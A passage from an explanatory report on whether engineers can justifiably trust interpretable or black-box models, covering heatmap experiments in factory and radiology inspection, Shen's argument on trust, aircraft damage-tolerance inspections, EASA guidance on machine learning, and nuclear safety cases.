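Heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points in the factory and by 4.7 among the radiologists. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of sound cases people passed and the share of faulty cases they caught, so passing everything would score 50%. Neither group took significantly longer with heatmaps. The AI alone would have achieved 95.6% in the factory, so workers who saw only its score did worse than if they had followed it.

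The radiologists' improvement came entirely from fewer false alarms. The heatmaps didn't help them find more lesions, but the share of healthy X-rays they correctly cleared rose from about 68% to 77%. They also overruled fewer of the AI's mistakes, so the heatmaps made them follow both good and bad advice more often. In the factory, the heatmaps helped workers both follow good advice and overrule bad advice.

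These figures are weak evidence about how people handle wrong advice, because the AI's scores imply it was wrong on only five images in each experiment. Five different images could have given quite different results.

*The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2024) studied wrong advice more directly, in two experiments that simulated inspection in a chocolate factory. Participants always saw whether the AI had classified a mould of chocolate bars as faulty, and in half of each experiment they also saw highlights on the image. The highlights made them faster. They reduced errors when they marked the fault, but did harm when they marked an intact area and the fault was elsewhere. Eye tracking showed that participants then spent less time searching the rest of the mould and so looked at the fault less often, although people differed widely.

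Written explanations carry a similar risk. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier research in which people believed plausible-sounding explanations without examining them closely. It proposes offering explanations mainly when a user's trust is low.

A factory worker can check a heatmap at once by looking at the marked spot for a missing component. The benefit in the Siemens factory may therefore extend to photographs of cracked concrete. It probably extends less well to vibration data from a bridge, because an engineer cannot look at a highlighted frequency and see the crack that may have caused it.

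### What these experiments do not compare

These experiments used AI systems with different explanations or none, or learned models that people could or could not read. None compared a physics-based model with a data-driven one, so none directly tests Cicirello's claim. The apartment model was readable, but its weight of $350,000 per bathroom came from sales data, not from a law of nature. People might treat such a weight differently from the stiffness of steel, which they can look up or measure.

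The participants also had little to lose, whereas a bridge manager who wrongly trusts a detector may be responsible for deaths. The apartment experiments paid a flat fee of $1.00 to $2.50, the Siemens workers received their normal wages, and the radiologists' pay did not depend on their performance.

There appear to be no experiments on this question with engineers who inspect or maintain structures. The closest are the code-review experiment and the one at Siemens, whose participants included some quality engineers and team leaders.

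To test directly whether engineers trust white-box models more, researchers could give maintenance engineers identical predictions of crack depth, some badly wrong, and tell half that the predictions came from a crack-growth equation and half that they came from a neural network. If the first group followed more of the predictions, both right and wrong, the label alone would have increased their trust. To find out whether visible assumptions help, the researchers could then show the equation to some of the engineers and check whether those engineers rejected more of the wrong predictions.

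One result from the apartment experiments suggests that the label might have little effect. In the third experiment, the researchers told some participants that the black box's predictions came from a human expert, and this did not change how much they relied on them. But the participants were members of the public and the comparison was between a person and a computer, so engineers might react differently to the name of a familiar physical law.

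### Can anyone justifiably trust a black box?

Shen (2022) argues in *Trust in AI* that interpretability, by which he means insight into a model's inner workings, is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. He starts from the idea that people trust a model to do a particular thing under particular conditions, an expectation he calls a contract. For example, a bridge owner might trust a detector to find 95% of cracks deeper than 5 mm on one bridge in all seasons.

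A trained model with fixed settings always gives the same output for the same input, so anyone who can run it freely can measure how it performs on any data they have, including data that match the contract. If it performs well enough, they have good reason to trust it without knowing how it works. Shen points out that doctors rely on electrocardiogram machines this way.

Being able to see inside a model is also not enough reason to trust it. Programmers can trust a short program after reading it, but they test a long one because they can't foresee everything it will do just by reading it. The Sleipner designers could read their finite-element model and still accepted shear forces that were far too low.

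The difficulty for engineers is getting enough data. Shen accepts that testing can take enormous effort and that people sometimes have no data from the conditions in the contract. They then have to infer the model's behaviour from other evidence, and he agrees that interpretability can help them do this with less data.

Rare failures usually provide too few cases to show how reliable a detector is. Suppose a detector raised an alarm for the one recorded fracture at Vänersborg. At the 95% confidence level, that single success would be compatible with a detection rate of only 5%. To demonstrate a detection rate of at least 90%, the detector would have to find 29 independent failures without missing any, and for 99% it would need 299, but no bridge owner has that many fractures on record.

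DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and offshore structures, writes in *Probabilistic machine learning for safety-critical applications* that relevant data are usually scarce in high-risk applications, where unlikely events matter as well as likely ones. It adds that models which fit the data well are often opaque, which makes them harder to prove wrong. But engineers often know something about causes and physical laws, and DNV wants to build this knowledge into learned models, for example by requiring that a model never predict a lower capacity for a structure because its material is stronger.

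Knowing the mechanism can justify predicting a failure that nobody has observed. For example, engineers can measure crack growth in hundreds of small steel specimens in a laboratory and apply the resulting law to a bridge member that has never cracked. This is reasonable if cracks grow the same way in both. If corrosion speeds up crack growth in the bridge, the laboratory results no longer apply, even if the law is easy to read. The law for O'Hagan's simple machine was also easy to read, but it gave nearly twice the true output at high effort.

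The two positions are closer than they seem. Shen counts physics built into a model as evidence about its behaviour, and DNV does not ask people to read every parameter. Engineers can also use their knowledge of the mechanism to test a black box. An engineer who knows that frozen ballast stiffens a bridge will ask for a damage detector to be tested in frost, even if it is a neural network. But if there are no records of damage in frost, somebody has to simulate that damage, and trust in the detector then depends on the physics-based model used to simulate it.

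Shen's argument therefore works well for a bearing detector in a factory with hundreds of past failures, provided that none of the test bearings were used to train the model, but it is much less useful to the owner of a single bridge.

### What else earns physics-based models trust

Engineers also trust physics-based models for reasons unrelated to how easy the models are to read. One is verification, or checking that a program solves its equations correctly, which engineers do by refining the mesh and running the program on problems with known answers. Another is validation, or comparing the model's predictions for real structures with measurements not used to calibrate it.

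Design codes add the experience of other engineers. A code prescribes formulas, loads and margins that committees have based on tests and past failures, so a designer does not have to justify each one. But everyone who uses a code shares its mistakes, such as the formula that overestimated the strength of Sleipner's walls.

Safety margins allow for some undetected errors. If engineers design a wall to resist 1.5 times the calculated force, it can survive a true force up to 50% higher than calculated. At Sleipner, the true shear force was about 90% higher than calculated, so a 50% margin could not have covered the error.

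A long record of use also helps, but only for similar structures and conditions. Repeatedly retraining a learned model makes such a record harder to build, because each new version may behave differently. The owner can keep the old version for comparison and repeat the tests after every change.

In aircraft maintenance, much of the trust can come from the surrounding procedures. *Machine Learning Requirements for the Airworthiness of Structural Health Monitoring Systems* (El Mir, King and colleagues, 2023) describes damage tolerance, a common approach for the main structure of modern aircraft. Engineers assume that fatigue cracks will occur, so they choose materials in which cracks grow at a manageable rate. These materials can still carry the highest load expected in service when a crack is large enough for a scheduled inspection to detect.

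Suppose a model predicts that a crack takes 12,000 flights to grow from a detectable size to a dangerous one, and the airline inspects every 4,000 flights, so there are three inspections in that time. If each has a 90% chance of finding the crack and the misses are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1%. If the model's stresses are 10% too low and the growth exponent is 3, the crack becomes dangerous after only about 8,750 flights. There are still at least two inspections before then, so the chance of missing the crack is at most 1%. An airline that relied on the model alone and planned a repair just before 12,000 flights would make the repair more than 3,000 flights too late.

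A data-driven model could have the same protection if the airline kept the inspections. The example also shows why it is hard to tell what engineers are trusting. If they do trust physics-based models more, the reason could be the one Cicirello gives, or it could be the codes, margins and inspections that usually accompany such models. No experiment has separated these explanations.

Trust in a model's predictions affects how much an airline gains from predictive maintenance. El Mir and colleagues observe that to get the full benefit, an airline must be willing to remove working components because an algorithm predicts that they will fail. The mechanic who removes such a part may find nothing wrong with it. An airline that cannot tell a useful early warning from a false alarm may soon stop acting on the predictions.

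### What aviation regulators ask of learned models

EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, writes in a paper for a September 2026 conference of civil aviation authorities that introducing AI cannot lower safety expectations. It wants evidence that a system performs its intended function safely and reliably within a declared operational domain, meaning the conditions for which the developer designed it. This includes robustness tests, control over changes to the system, monitoring in service, and checks on how the developer collected, selected and labelled the data.

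EASA also suggests questions that authorities could ask at an early stage. Several of them address causes of failure that affect models of bridges and machines too:

| EASA's question, in brief | Failure that it could help to expose |
|---|---|
| How did the developer select and label the data, and are they representative? | Wrong labels, or faulty and healthy records from different conditions |
| Does the validation cover abnormal conditions and edge cases? | Sensor faults, frost or unusual loads |
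| What should the system not be used for? | Predictions far outside the training data |
| How will the operator detect drift and declining performance? | A drifting sensor or a change of lubricant |
| Is the expected human role realistic? | People who follow wrong advice or ignore good advice |

EASA treats transparency and explainability as one theme. It describes them as the information that users, organisations and authorities need to understand a system's intended function, limitations, assumptions and outputs, and it wants the level of explanation to suit the safety and operational context. This covers parts of both interpretability and explainability as Cicirello uses the terms. The description does not require that anyone can read a model's parameters, and it omits quantified uncertainty, which Cicirello considers essential.

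An earlier EASA document, Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (March 2024), separates the two purposes more clearly. It places explainability during development and after operations under AI assurance, and operational explainability, for the people who use the system, under human factors. EASA also lists limits on how well people can understand a model's behaviour among the main challenges, and notes that aviation's high safety standards are pushing some applicants towards methods based on expert knowledge. This is some evidence that regulation favours models with explicit reasoning, but it does not show that engineers trust them more.

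The amount of evidence a tool needs depends on how far people rely on its output. EASA proposes that a software tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies everything it produces. If an organisation relies on the output in a safety-related activity without such checks, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. For example, if a program recommends which parts of a wing to inspect first, but mechanics still inspect every part on schedule, a mistake would mainly affect the order of the work. If the airline uses the same program to cancel inspections, a mistake could leave a crack undetected, so the program would need much stronger evidence.

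EASA warns that people may trust a system too much or too little, and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. As an example of too much trust, Shen cites Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, which crashed after the pilots kept relying on the autopilot when an altimeter had failed. An autopilot is a conventional engineered system, so excessive trust is not limited to learned models.

As of September 2026, EASA's detailed specifications for trustworthy AI were still a proposal. EASA published them in November 2025 in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act and expects them to maintain the current level of safety. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal was due in 2026. Applicants can already use the objectives in Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper, but EASA describes that issue as neither definitive nor detailed guidance.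 In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 for comment, which would extend the guidance to more techniques and to systems that operate with little or no human involvement.

### Nuclear power

Nuclear engineers also have to justify a model to people who did not build it. They rely on safety cases, documented arguments that a plant is safe for a particular use. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, safety cases already depend on quantified margins and statements of confidence, and the industry has been slow to adopt opaque algorithms because engineers must be able to trace and defend a result. The magazine suggests that models with uncertainty estimates and clear links to their data and assumptions would fit more easily into a safety case.

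The article draws mainly on an interview with digiLab, a British company that sells such models, so it is weak evidence of what nuclear regulators would accept. Its examples are also mostly from fusion research. The UK Atomic Energy Authority uses the company's software to choose which plasma simulations to run, and designers of a planned fusion plant use it to decide where to put sensors. A badly chosen simulation wastes some computing time, but a wrong prediction about a crack in a working reactor could be far more serious, so success in choosing simulations would do little to justify relying on the software to predict cracks.
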